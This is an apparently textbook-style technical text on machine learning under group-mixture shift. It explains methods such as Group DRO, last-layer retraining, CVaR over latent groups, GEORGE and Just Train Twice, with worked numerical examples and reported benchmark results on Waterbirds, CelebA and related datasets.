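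Completing the square shows where the best compromise lies. The expression in large brackets equals $(1/n_0+1/n_1)(\lambda-\alpha)^2$ plus a constant, so the bound is the sum of two parabolas, one lowest at $\beta$ and the other at $\alpha$. Its minimum is

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\beta+\gamma\,\alpha, \qquad \gamma = \frac{V(1/n_0+1/n_1)}{B+V(1/n_0+1/n_1)}.$$

Statisticians call this kind of compromise shrinkage. The weight moves closer to the training mixture when the minority sample is small or the groups are similar. As the samples from both groups grow, $\gamma$ tends to zero and full correction becomes optimal. If one classifier is best for both groups, $B$ is zero and the bound is lowest with ordinary training.

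The constants are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying several values of $\gamma$ and choosing the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data. The method requires group labels, known target proportions and stability within each group. The theory also assumes a strongly convex training objective, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. The published proof omits a first-order term when it bounds the estimation error. Including that term would keep the general form of the bound but enlarge the constants, which is another reason to choose $\gamma$ from data.

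The measured gains are small. On simulated data with a minority share of 10% in training and 50% in the target, the average log loss over 20 runs was 0.542 for a weight of 30%, 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for ordinary training, with standard deviations of about 0.04. In a harder test, Asiaee and Aryan predicted income from census data for a target population that was half women, using 500 training rows of which only about five described women. Shrinkage reached an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 81.3% for full correction and 82.1% for no correction. Its main benefit was stability across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points compared with 2.2 for full correction.

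### Retraining only the last layer

Rebalancing does not have to involve the whole network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, applies it to the last layer:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and treat the output of the frozen layers as a list of features for each image.
3. Fit a new linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these features, on a small set of data with equal groups.

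Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* that the method builds on the finding that ordinary training on skewed data often teaches a network the core features as well as the spurious ones, even if its last layer relies too much on the spurious ones. In a balanced set of bird photographs, the background does not help to predict the class, so a new last layer trained on that set is unlikely to rely on it much.

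A small balanced set can be enough to retrain the last layer, because that layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network. Using held-out images also avoids fitting the layer to examples that the network has memorised. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, retraining on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy from 71% to 92%. But a new last layer cannot use a core feature that the frozen layers do not extract.

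The choice between full and partial weighting also matters here, because the balanced set is small. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) made the bias-variance argument before Asiaee and Aryan, in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. They optimise the weights and the model's parameters together and report that this significantly improves several weighting methods for last-layer retraining.

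### Group DRO and its weight updates

All these methods require a target mixture. Group DRO, the worst-case method of Sagawa and colleagues, does without one by considering every mixture of the groups. As with worst-group accuracy, the least favourable mixture for a fixed classifier consists entirely of its worst group. Writing $q$ for a possible mixture and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, this gives

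$$\min_\theta\,\max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta\,\max_g R_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side suggests training only on whichever group is currently worst. An earlier algorithm did this, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings because the choice of group can change abruptly. Their algorithm changes the mixture $q$ gradually, starting from equal weights. In its simplest form, each step works as follows:

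1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on this example, and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, with the size of the adjustment proportional to $q_g$.

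The table shows three rounds of weight updates with $\eta=1$. The losses are invented, and for simplicity each round updates all four groups at once. Between the second and third rounds, the model gets better on waterbirds on land and worse on landbirds on water.

| Group | Loss in rounds 1 and 2 | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 | Loss in round 3 | Weight after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
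| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

In the first round, for example, the weight of waterbirds on land goes from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^1.2 = 0.83, and dividing by the sum of all four new weights gives 0.45. In the third round, landbirds on water have the highest loss, so their weight rises and the weight of waterbirds on land begins to fall. The weights stop changing only when every group with nonzero weight has the same loss.

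Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, averaging the models over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss that approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural network losses are not convex, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

Convexity also determines whether a fixed set of weights could replace the algorithm. For a convex loss, Sagawa and colleagues prove that ordinary training under some fixed weighting has the worst-case solution among its minimisers. But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the worst-case problem, and equal group weights are only a guess. Without convexity, no suitable weighting may exist. They give an example with two data points, where a compromise model has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Under every weighting, training instead selects a model that fits one point well but has a loss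 of 1 on the other. If that model's loss on the first point were zero, its average loss under equal weights would be 0.5, below the compromise model's 0.6.

### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

A network that fits every training example has a training loss near zero even in its worst group, so Group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached almost perfect training accuracy in every group and a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO helped under standard settings, but much less than with stronger regularisation.

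Increasing the penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 on CelebA and 10,000 on Waterbirds prevented the networks from fitting every training example, so the training objective now affected which ones they got wrong. On CelebA, networks classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training images correctly with ordinary training, compared with 93.4% with Group DRO. The stronger penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in each group, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. Worst-group test accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with Group DRO.

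Stopping training early worked in a similar way. On MultiNLI it was the more useful option, since a stronger penalty did not help there.

Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the regularised Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before comparing the groups, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by about six points.

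### Scaling a trained model's outputs

Wei and colleagues' method, DROPS, applies worst-case reasoning to a model that is already trained. Users choose a reference mixture, such as equal classes, and a radius $\delta$. DROPS then aims to maximise accuracy on the least favourable mixture within that radius. A radius of zero makes the objective mean accuracy over the classes or groups, and a very large radius makes it worst-group accuracy.

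Suppose the reference mixture for the two-feature classifier is 50% minority cases, and the radius is measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Accuracy on the reference mixture is 65.6%. A radius of 0.05 allows minority shares of up to about 66%, where accuracy is 55.0%. Once the radius reaches 0.69, it allows a population of only minority cases, where accuracy is 31.8%.

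DROPS uses the prior correction formula with the classes as groups and the least favourable class mixture $g$ in place of an estimated one. It finds $g$ on held-out data over repeated rounds. Each round updates a penalty that keeps the mixture within the radius, shifts weight towards the classes with the highest loss, and rescales the model's probabilities accordingly. The final scores are an average over the rounds. Wei and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case loss approaches the best possible value if the held-out sample is large and the model's probabilities are accurate. The same network can be used for several values of $\delta$ because none of these steps retrains it.

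With two classes, the basic version has only one adjustable number, the factor by which it scales one class relative to the other. This suits CelebA, where the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so scaling up "blond" helps them. Waterbirds needs opposite corrections on water and on land, which no single factor can provide. In Wei and colleagues' tests, scaling improved worst-group accuracy much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. They also describe a version with separate factors for each attribute value, which can be used when the attribute is known for every new case, for example when it is the type of sensor that recorded the case.

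### Allowing the data inside a group to change

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the groups, but it assumes that the training examples represent each group well. With 56 images, this is doubtful. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, therefore minimise the highest loss over a larger set of distributions:

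$$\left\{\sum_g q_g Q_g : \; q \text{ is any mixture, and } W_\infty(Q_g, P_g)\le \varepsilon_g \text{ for every } g\right\}.$$

The set is hierarchical because it allows change at two levels. The proportions $q$ can vary freely, and each group's distribution $P_g$ can change to a nearby distribution $Q_g$. The distance $W_\infty$, a form of Wasserstein distance, is the furthest any example has to move when one distribution is rearranged into the other as efficiently as possible. Jo and colleagues measure it on the features the network computes just before its last layer, and they do not allow an example's class to change.

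They chose this distance because many alternatives only allow changes to the weights of examples already in the training set. If the 56 training images of waterbirds on land happened to include no pelicans, reweighting could not add one. Moving the features of the existing images might produce something closer to a pelican.

The permitted distance is $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that the user sets, so smaller groups get more room for change. In Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. For each training example, the algorithm makes the following changes to Group DRO:

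1. It computes the example's features and moves them a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
2. If the features have moved further than $\varepsilon_g$, it brings them back to that limit.
3. It uses the loss on the altered features to update the group weights and the network, as in Group DRO.

With $\varepsilon=0$, this is Group DRO. When $\varepsilon>0$, the training objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the set, because some of the altered features may not correspond to any real image. Jo and colleagues expect the gap between the two to be small for modern networks but do not prove it. Their method did better than Group DRO in tests that deliberately changed the contents of minority groups. It has no guarantee against changes larger than $\varepsilon_g$, and their convergence proof, like that of Sagawa and colleagues, covers only convex losses.

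### Whether worst-case training is too pessimistic

Preparing for every mixture can lower accuracy if the mixture hardly changes. In the two-feature example, worst-case training produces a classifier that uses only the core feature. This lowers accuracy on the training mixture by about 12 points and improves accuracy only when the minority share exceeds the 22.5% calculated earlier.

Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, trace such losses in average accuracy to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. They argue for importance weighting that targets the test population. This is the right objective for average accuracy, but it requires knowing that population. Their method instead assumes that all attribute values are equally common within each class at test time.

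Sagawa and colleagues agree that worst-case training can be too pessimistic when the set of distributions is very general. A set of all distributions within some distance of the training data can include implausible populations, and a model trained to handle them may do badly on realistic ones. They therefore use prior knowledge of spurious correlations to define the groups, and let only the group proportions change. In their main comparison, average accuracy at the training proportions fell by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points.

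Jo and colleagues add that researchers studying spurious correlations usually assume the new group proportions are not reliably known. That uncertainty is a good reason to consider every mixture, but it is absent when a census or hospital records supply the proportions. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend DRO when the target proportions are uncertain and their own weights when the proportions are known.

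Group DRO can be too pessimistic even when the groups are carefully defined. Suppose annotators mislabelled many of the waterbirds on land. The loss in that group would stay high for any classifier that had not memorised the errors, so Group DRO would keep giving that group weight at the expense of others that could still improve.

Partial knowledge of the proportions can reduce the accuracy lost by training for the worst case. The set used by Jo and colleagues and the radius used by Wei and colleagues can both exclude mixtures that are too far from a reference. In the two-feature example, suppose the minority share will be between 5% and 20%, with the classes still equally common. The classifier with the best worst-case accuracy is then the one that is optimal at 20%, which still uses the attribute but gives it less influence. Its accuracy is 93.8% at a minority share of 5% and 88.8% at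 20%. The classifier optimised for the training mixture falls to 85.8% at 20%, and the core-only classifier stays at 84.1% throughout.

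## Finding the groups when they are not labelled

Rebalancing and Group DRO require a group label for each training example, which few datasets include. Without these labels, developers can protect every group above a minimum size, infer the groups from a trained model, or build a predictor that does not depend on a single feature. Each option relies on an assumption about the groups instead of labels.

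### Worst-case loss with a minimum group size

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, assume that a hidden group makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the training data. They write the distribution of training inputs as

$$P_X = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q', \qquad \alpha \ge \alpha_0,$$

where $Q$ is the hidden group and $Q'$ is everything else. Since nobody knows $Q$, they minimise the loss on the least favourable $Q$ that fits this equation:

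$$\min_\theta\,\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[\,r_\theta(x)\,].$$

Here $r_\theta(x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$, averaged over the labels that such an input can have.

The size bound $\alpha_0$ limits how far training can concentrate on hard cases. The density of $Q$ can be at most $1/\alpha_0$ times the training density, so with $\alpha_0 = 10\%$ no input can count more than ten times as much as in ordinary training. The least favourable $Q$ therefore consists of the inputs with the highest expected loss, up to a total share of $\alpha_0$. Lowering $\alpha_0$ from near 100% to near zero would move the objective from the ordinary average loss to the loss at the single worst input. Covering the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds would require an $\alpha_0$ of at most 1.2%, which allows weights of up to 86.

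The average over the worst share of cases is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It can also be computed with a cut-off $\eta$:

$$\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[r_\theta(x)] = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_\theta(x)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Only inputs with an expected loss above the cut-off contribute to the second term. The more common form of CVaR in machine learning replaces $r_\theta(x)$ with the loss on each example. This form is never lower than the version above, and the two are equal if the input determines the label. They can be very different when labels are noisy.

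### How mislabelled cases attract the weight

Suppose a training set has 900 cases of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, and the inputs show which is which. Annotators mislabelled 90 of the common cases and none of the rare ones. The current model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on common cases and 40% on rare ones. Its log loss is 0.11 on a correctly labelled common case, 2.30 on a mislabelled one and 0.92 on a rare case.

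With $\alpha_0 = 10\%$, CVaR over single examples selects the 100 highest losses, which belong to the 90 mislabelled cases and ten of the rare ones. Averaging the loss within each kind of input instead gives common cases an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33, well below the 0.92 on rare cases, so all the weight goes to the rare cases. The table shows how the weight changes with the size bound.

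| Minimum group size | Single examples: weight on mislabelled cases | Single examples: weight on rare cases | Expected loss: weight on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

A model trained on the single-example weights at 5% or 10% would mainly become less confident about common cases it already classifies correctly. A larger bound limits how much the mislabelled cases can dominate, but it also weakens the protection for a small group.

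Duchi and colleagues show a similar effect in a regression problem where outcomes are noisy for 85% of the data and noise-free for the other 15%. CVaR over single examples puts its weight mostly on noisy examples from the majority, while the version based on expected loss is unaffected by the noise.

### Estimating the expected loss at each input

Most datasets have only one label per input, which is not enough to calculate an expected loss directly. Repeated labels solve this problem where they exist. In a word-similarity dataset that Duchi and colleagues use, for example, 13 people rated each pair of words. For other data, they assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Their algorithm can transfer loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. It can therefore move most of the excess loss away from a mislabelled example surrounded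 by correctly labelled ones, but not away from a whole region of high losses.

A smoothness constant sets the penalty on transfers. When the constant is zero, there is no penalty and the method reduces to ordinary training. As the constant grows, transfers stop and the method approaches CVaR over single examples.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions $d$ grows. In the version that Duchi and colleagues prefer, the bound on estimation error is of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples. With 50 dimensions, halving the error bound would take $2^{51}$ times as much data. They consider this rate pessimistic, and in a simulation with 50 dimensions their method did better than both ordinary training and single-example CVaR once it had more than 1,000 examples. The size bound $\alpha_0$ also did not have to be exact. When it was set to 30% and the true minority share was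 15%, the loss was at most 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the groups, for every size of worst-off group they tested.

The more serious restriction is that the probability of each label given the input must be the same in every hidden group. Mixture shift often violates this covariate shift assumption. In the two-feature example, the best classifier for the training data already has the lowest possible expected loss at every input, so no other classifier has a lower expected loss under any choice of $Q$. The worst-case objective would select the same classifier, with its minority accuracy of 31.8%. The objective can help only when the model is too simple, or the training data too limited, to do well at every input.

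Duchi and colleagues relax the assumption for problems such as predicting reoffending, where unrecorded factors like income may affect the outcome and differ between groups. They let the expected loss at an input vary by up to a chosen amount $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the objective again approaches CVaR over single examples, and mislabelled examples regain their influence.

### Whether hidden groups can be identified

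Without further assumptions, the training data are not enough to identify which groups matter. Any distribution that satisfies the size bound could be a hidden group, so the same data can be divided in many ways. Photographs of waterbirds could be split by background, species, pose or brightness, and the class labels would fit every split equally well. Estimating new group proportions from unlabelled data was easier because the distribution within each group was already known.

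*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) partly explains when unlabelled groups can be separated in a network's feature space. If two groups in the same class have identical feature distributions, no method can separate them there, but the network must also be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between them. If a classifier is right on 99% of one group and 32% of another in the same class, their distributions can overlap by at most about a third.

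A separable group is not necessarily meaningful. The set of misclassified images in a class is separable from the rest by definition, but it may contain only blurred photographs and mislabelled ones. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that each group follows a normal distribution in some underlying feature space. A mixture of distinct normal distributions can be decomposed in only one way, so under this assumption the groups could be identified with unlimited data. In practice, neither the right feature space nor the number of groups is known.

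### Clustering within each class

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, which dates from 2020, uses a trained network's features as a substitute for the unknown feature space. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the class labels.
2. Take the output of its second-to-last layer for every training example, and compress it to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples separately within each class.
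4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Clustering within each class matters because a network trained to separate the classes will place them far apart, so clustering all the data together might only rediscover the class labels.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated. Waterbirds on land, for example, are only 5% of waterbirds in training, and an algorithm that minimises total distance may reduce it more by splitting a large cluster than by isolating a small one. Sohoni and colleagues therefore create too many clusters, then discard the spurious ones. If spurious clusters remain, Group DRO may give extra weight to arbitrary collections of hard cases.

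On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced worst-group error by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for Group DRO with true group labels. Clustering therefore gave less than half the benefit of annotation. Sohoni and colleagues also prove that worst-group error approaches its best value at the same rate as with true group labels if the estimated groups are accurate enough, but the proof does not cover clusters that miss a group.

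Identifying groups more accurately cannot remove every accuracy gap. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that a classifier handles poorly because they are rare from groups that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Group labels can help improve accuracy on the rare groups, but no classifier can separate cases that look the same.

### Treating a first model's errors as minority cases

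*Just Train Twice* (2021) replaces clustering with a simpler rule:

1. Train a regularised model in the ordinary way.
2. Record which training examples it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model that gives these examples more weight.

The rule assumes that the first model relies on the attribute, so that its mistakes are mostly minority cases. It also needs the first model to make mistakes on the training set, since a network that had memorised the whole set would leave no examples to reweight.

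In the two-feature example, the assumption is mostly right. Among 10,000 training cases, the best classifier misclassifies 341 of the 500 minority cases and 64 of the 9,500 majority cases, so minority cases make up 84% of the errors, compared with 5% of the data. But the other 159 minority cases get no extra weight, and the 341 are not typical of their groups, because their core feature is too weak or misleading to outweigh the attribute.

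Suppose training multiplies the weight of each error by 19, the ratio of majority to minority cases. If the second model can set only one threshold on the core feature for each attribute value, a threshold of zero gives the lowest weighted error. The second model then ignores the attribute and is right 84.1% of the time in every group.

A second model without this restriction would reach only 54.9% on minority cases and 84.8% on majority cases. When the attribute is +1 and the core feature is between −2.94 and −1.47, the first model predicts −1 and is usually right. But all its errors there belong to class +1 and now count 19 times, so the unrestricted model learns to predict +1 for these inputs. Reweighting errors can make a flexible model reverse good predictions, although the danger is smaller when the core feature and the labels contain little noise.

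### Selecting examples by their loss

A trained model's losses give more detail than a list of its errors. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses these losses to build a balanced dataset. Its method, Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), selects the $k$ held-out examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class, then retrains the model's last layer on them.

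The method treats high-loss examples as the minority and low-loss examples as the majority. Ghaznavi and colleagues found that on Waterbirds and CelebA, smaller high-loss selections contained a larger share of minority examples. The method uses held-out data, so it does not need the original training set. Their theory assumes that the model's scores for the minority and the majority of a class each follow a normal distribution.

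However, equal numbers do not make the selection representative. In the two-feature example, the 40 highest-loss cases out of 5,000 in each class are almost all minority cases, but the core feature points to the wrong class in nearly all of them. A last layer fitted to these cases could learn too little from the core feature. A larger $k$ would add minority cases that are more typical, but it would also add more majority cases, so the method depends on choosing $k$ well.

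### Diverse prototypical ensembles

Another option is to combine classifiers that use different features, without identifying the groups. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) assumes that if one decision rule fails on a group, others are likely to succeed.

As in deep feature reweighting, they keep an ordinary network and refit only its last layer, which they replace with prototype classifiers. A prototype is a point in feature space that represents a class, and an input $x$ with features $f(x)$ gets a higher probability for class $y$ the closer it lies to that class's prototype $p_y$:

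$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\,p_k)}}.$$

The distance $D$ compares the directions of the two vectors and multiplies the result by a learned factor. To and colleagues train 15 prototypes per class, one after another, on held-out data. Two measures keep them from all learning the same rule:

- Each new set of prototypes uses a different random sample with equal classes, or with equal groups if group labels exist.
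- A penalty discourages a new prototype from pointing in the same or the opposite direction as earlier prototypes of its class, which stay fixed.

The ensemble then averages the predicted probabilities. It can still misclassify a minority group if too few members use a suitable feature. Suppose three of five members rely on the background and give a waterbird on land a 20% probability of being a waterbird, while two rely on the bird and give it 90%. The average is 48%, so the ensemble classifies it as a landbird. The penalty encourages differences between prototypes, but it does not ensure that those differences match the groups that will become common.

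In To and colleagues' tests, random samples and the penalty both improved worst-group accuracy. On four datasets, 15 prototypes per class did an average of 3.7% better than one, in relative terms, and adding more did not help further. On the same datasets, the full method improved on ordinary training by an average of about 16%, calculated from the published results. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from refitting the classifier on balanced held-out data, and less from diversity.

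To and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of why diversity helps. As an exploratory check, they used ChatGPT to describe the Waterbirds images closest to each prototype, and the descriptions included common themes such as habitat and pose. This suggests that some prototypes correspond to recognisable groups, but does not show those groups explain the gain.

### Rescaling attention in a tabular model

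The DR-TFM method of Kim and colleagues combines inferred groups with a small change to the predictor. It adapts TabPFN, the tabular model described earlier, which classifies a row by its attention to labelled training rows. The main version works as follows:

1. Compute a TabPFN embedding, a list of 512 numbers, for every training row, and cluster the embeddings within each class.
2. Keep 70% of the rows as the labelled context that TabPFN consults, and use the other 30% to measure losses.
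3. Apply Group DRO to the clusters, but train only a small network that adjusts the attention weights.

TabPFN represents the row to be classified by a query vector $u$ and each context row $i$ by a key vector $k_i$. The small network computes a scaling factor for each coordinate of the query. If $s$ is the vector of these factors and $\odot$ denotes multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the attention weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ on two context rows satisfy

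$$\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (k_i-k_j)\cdot(u\odot s).$$

For example, let $u = (2, 1)$ and $k_i-k_j = (1, -1.5)$. Without rescaling, the right-hand side is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so row $i$ gets about 1.6 times as much attention as row $j$. With scaling factors of 0.5 and 1.5, it is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so row $j$ gets about 3.5 times as much as row $i$. Rescaling can therefore make a minority row attend more to similar rows without changing the embeddings. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, adaptation raised the typical minority row's attention to its own group from 23% to 56%.

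The network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of TabPFN's. Averaged over five tabular datasets, its worst-group accuracy was 47.3% when Kim and colleagues trained it on average loss and 72.6% when they used Group DRO with the estimated groups, so its small size does not explain the improvement. DR-TFM therefore depends on embeddings that already separate the relevant groups.

DR-TFM's results also depend on the number of clusters. Selecting the number by silhouette score gave two clusters per class on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell to 61.4% with eight clusters per class. GEORGE was more sensitive in the same comparison, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 63.8% to 44.5%. However, the number of clusters made little difference to DR-TFM on census income data from three US states.

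In a more worrying case, Kim and colleagues trained on income data from Massachusetts and tested on data from Michigan, and adaptation lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%. Accuracy recovered when they used the true groups, so they suggest that the estimated groups may not have matched those in the evaluation.

### Group labels in the validation data

Developers may still need group labels to choose the settings of a method that trains without them. *Just Train Twice* requires them to choose how heavily to weight the first model's errors and when to stop training that model. Average validation accuracy is a poor guide to either choice because the minority group barely affects it. The method is therefore designed for developers who have group labels on a validation set much smaller than the training set.

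To and colleagues report results with and without group annotations, but they describe choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation data. If they used the true groups for this step, even the results without annotations relied indirectly on group labels. The dependence may be slight, because changing the two main settings moved performance by only 1 to 2% on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs. Group labels had a larger effect when they also determined the samples that trained the prototypes, raising worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 91.7% on MetaShift, though it stayed at 94.1% on Waterbirds.

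Developers who have group-labelled validation data can also train on them. In results that To and colleagues collected, deep feature reweighting with such data had a higher worst-group accuracy than *Just Train Twice* on all four datasets that had figures for both methods, including 92.9% compared with 86.7% on Waterbirds. An error-based method is therefore most useful when the labelled set is large enough to compare models but too small to train on.

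GEORGE and DR-TFM avoid the need for true group labels by measuring worst-group accuracy on the estimated groups. The same clustering then guides both training and model selection, so if it misses a group, validation does not reveal the omission. This may have happened in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

EVaLS instead infers a separate set of groups for validation by using a trained model's predictions to split each class's validation data into two "environments" with different mixtures. It then selects the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between a class's two environments. A model that relies on the spurious attribute only has to do visibly worse in one environment, so the environments do not have to match the true groups. For MultiNLI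 and CivilComments, where other kinds of imbalance matter more, Ghaznavi and colleagues highlight a version that uses true group labels for selection.

Even true labels cover only the attributes that someone thought to annotate. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each picture combines a photograph, which determines the class, with a small image whose colour and style are spurious attributes. Only style was labelled. Methods that used more of the style labels were less effective against the two shortcuts together, since a model can stop relying on style and still rely on colour.

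## Experiments that vary group frequencies on purpose

When accuracy falls on new data, the cause may be a change in group frequencies, a change within the groups, or a group that nobody identified. Researchers can distinguish these causes by controlling the frequencies themselves. Some train a model once and evaluate it on many mixtures, while others vary the training mixture and keep the test set fixed.

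### Changing the correlation at evaluation

Sun and colleagues evaluated models on 21 mixtures of each of two image datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, the model distinguishes the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the attribute is the digit's colour. In CheXpert, the model detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the attribute is the patient's sex. Across the mixtures, the share of cases that follow a given pairing of class and attribute falls from 100% to 0%, where the pairing is fully reversed, in steps of five percentage points. They trained the models on a mixture in which this share was 95%.

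Sex is an easy shortcut in these X-rays. Linear classifiers fitted to features from a pretrained network reached an AUC of 0.973 for sex, compared with 0.861 for effusion. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the frontal view, in which breasts are often visible.

Within-group stability holds by design in both tasks. The experimenters coloured the digits at random, with probabilities that depended only on the mixture. They drew all the X-ray mixtures from one collection, using different patients for training and testing.

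As the minority share rose, the AUC of ordinary models fell steadily. It stayed roughly flat for models trained on balanced data or with logit adjustment, which make little use of the attribute. For models adapted to each mixture by EM, AUC was high at both ends of the range and lowest in the middle.

The two-feature example produces the same three shapes. AUC compares one case from each class, so it depends on the groups of both cases. If a share $m$ of each class belongs to the minority, the AUC of a fixed classifier is

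$$(1-m)^2\,U_{\text{maj,maj}} + m(1-m)\,(U_{\text{maj,min}}+U_{\text{min,maj}}) + m^2\,U_{\text{min,min}}.$$

Each $U$ is the probability that a case from class +1 scores higher than a case from the other class, given the groups of the two cases. For the classifier that is best at a 5% minority share, $U$ is almost 1 if both cases come from majority groups, 0.921 if one does, and 0.252 if neither does. The table compares this fixed classifier with one that uses only the core feature and one corrected for the true mixture.

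| Minority share at evaluation | AUC, fixed classifier using the attribute | AUC, core feature only | AUC, corrected for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in training) | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| 25% | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| 50% | 0.774 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 75% | 0.550 | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| 95% | 0.318 | 0.921 | 0.990 |

The fixed classifier gets worse only because the pairs it ranks badly become more common. The core-only classifier ranks all kinds of pair equally well, so its line is flat. The corrected classifier does well at both ends of the U because a reversed link is as informative as the original one. At a minority share of 50%, there is no link to use, so the U touches the core-only classifier's line.

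The pattern was similar for gradient-boosted decision trees on Colored MNIST and for a neural network trained on the raw X-ray images. However, the comparison favoured the adapted models because only they received unlabelled images from each new mixture. The experiment also covers only one attribute, which was labelled in training. The 2025 method of Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, can use the attribute directly when the new data include it.

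### Majority and minority accuracy across 500 models

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them all on a single mixture, with the majority and minority groups at 50% each. The 500 models cover every combination of five network architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths, all with ordinary training.

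The experiments tested a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with accuracy on data like the training data. If this held for mixture shift, developers could predict a model's accuracy on a new mixture from its accuracy on the original one.

Three of the six datasets have a spurious correlation:

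- In MetaShift, 88% of the training cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors.
- In a version of Waterbirds, 80% of the birds of each class are on the matching background.
- In a subset of CIFAR-10, the task is to tell things that move by air from things that move by land. Aeroplanes make up 90% of the "air" images, and horses make up 90% of the "land" images, so the difference between vehicles and animals is a shortcut.

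In the other three datasets, one kind of picture is rarer, and a picture's kind is unrelated to its class. In PACS, for example, 67% of the training pictures are photographs and 33% are cartoons.

On the datasets with a spurious correlation, plotting the models by majority and minority accuracy produced a curve that Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". Along part of the curve, models that were more accurate on the majority were less accurate on the minority, and along another part both accuracies rose together. The datasets without a spurious correlation showed only a slight bend, which disappeared on a probit scale. This scale converts accuracies into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The moon shape remained on the probit scale.

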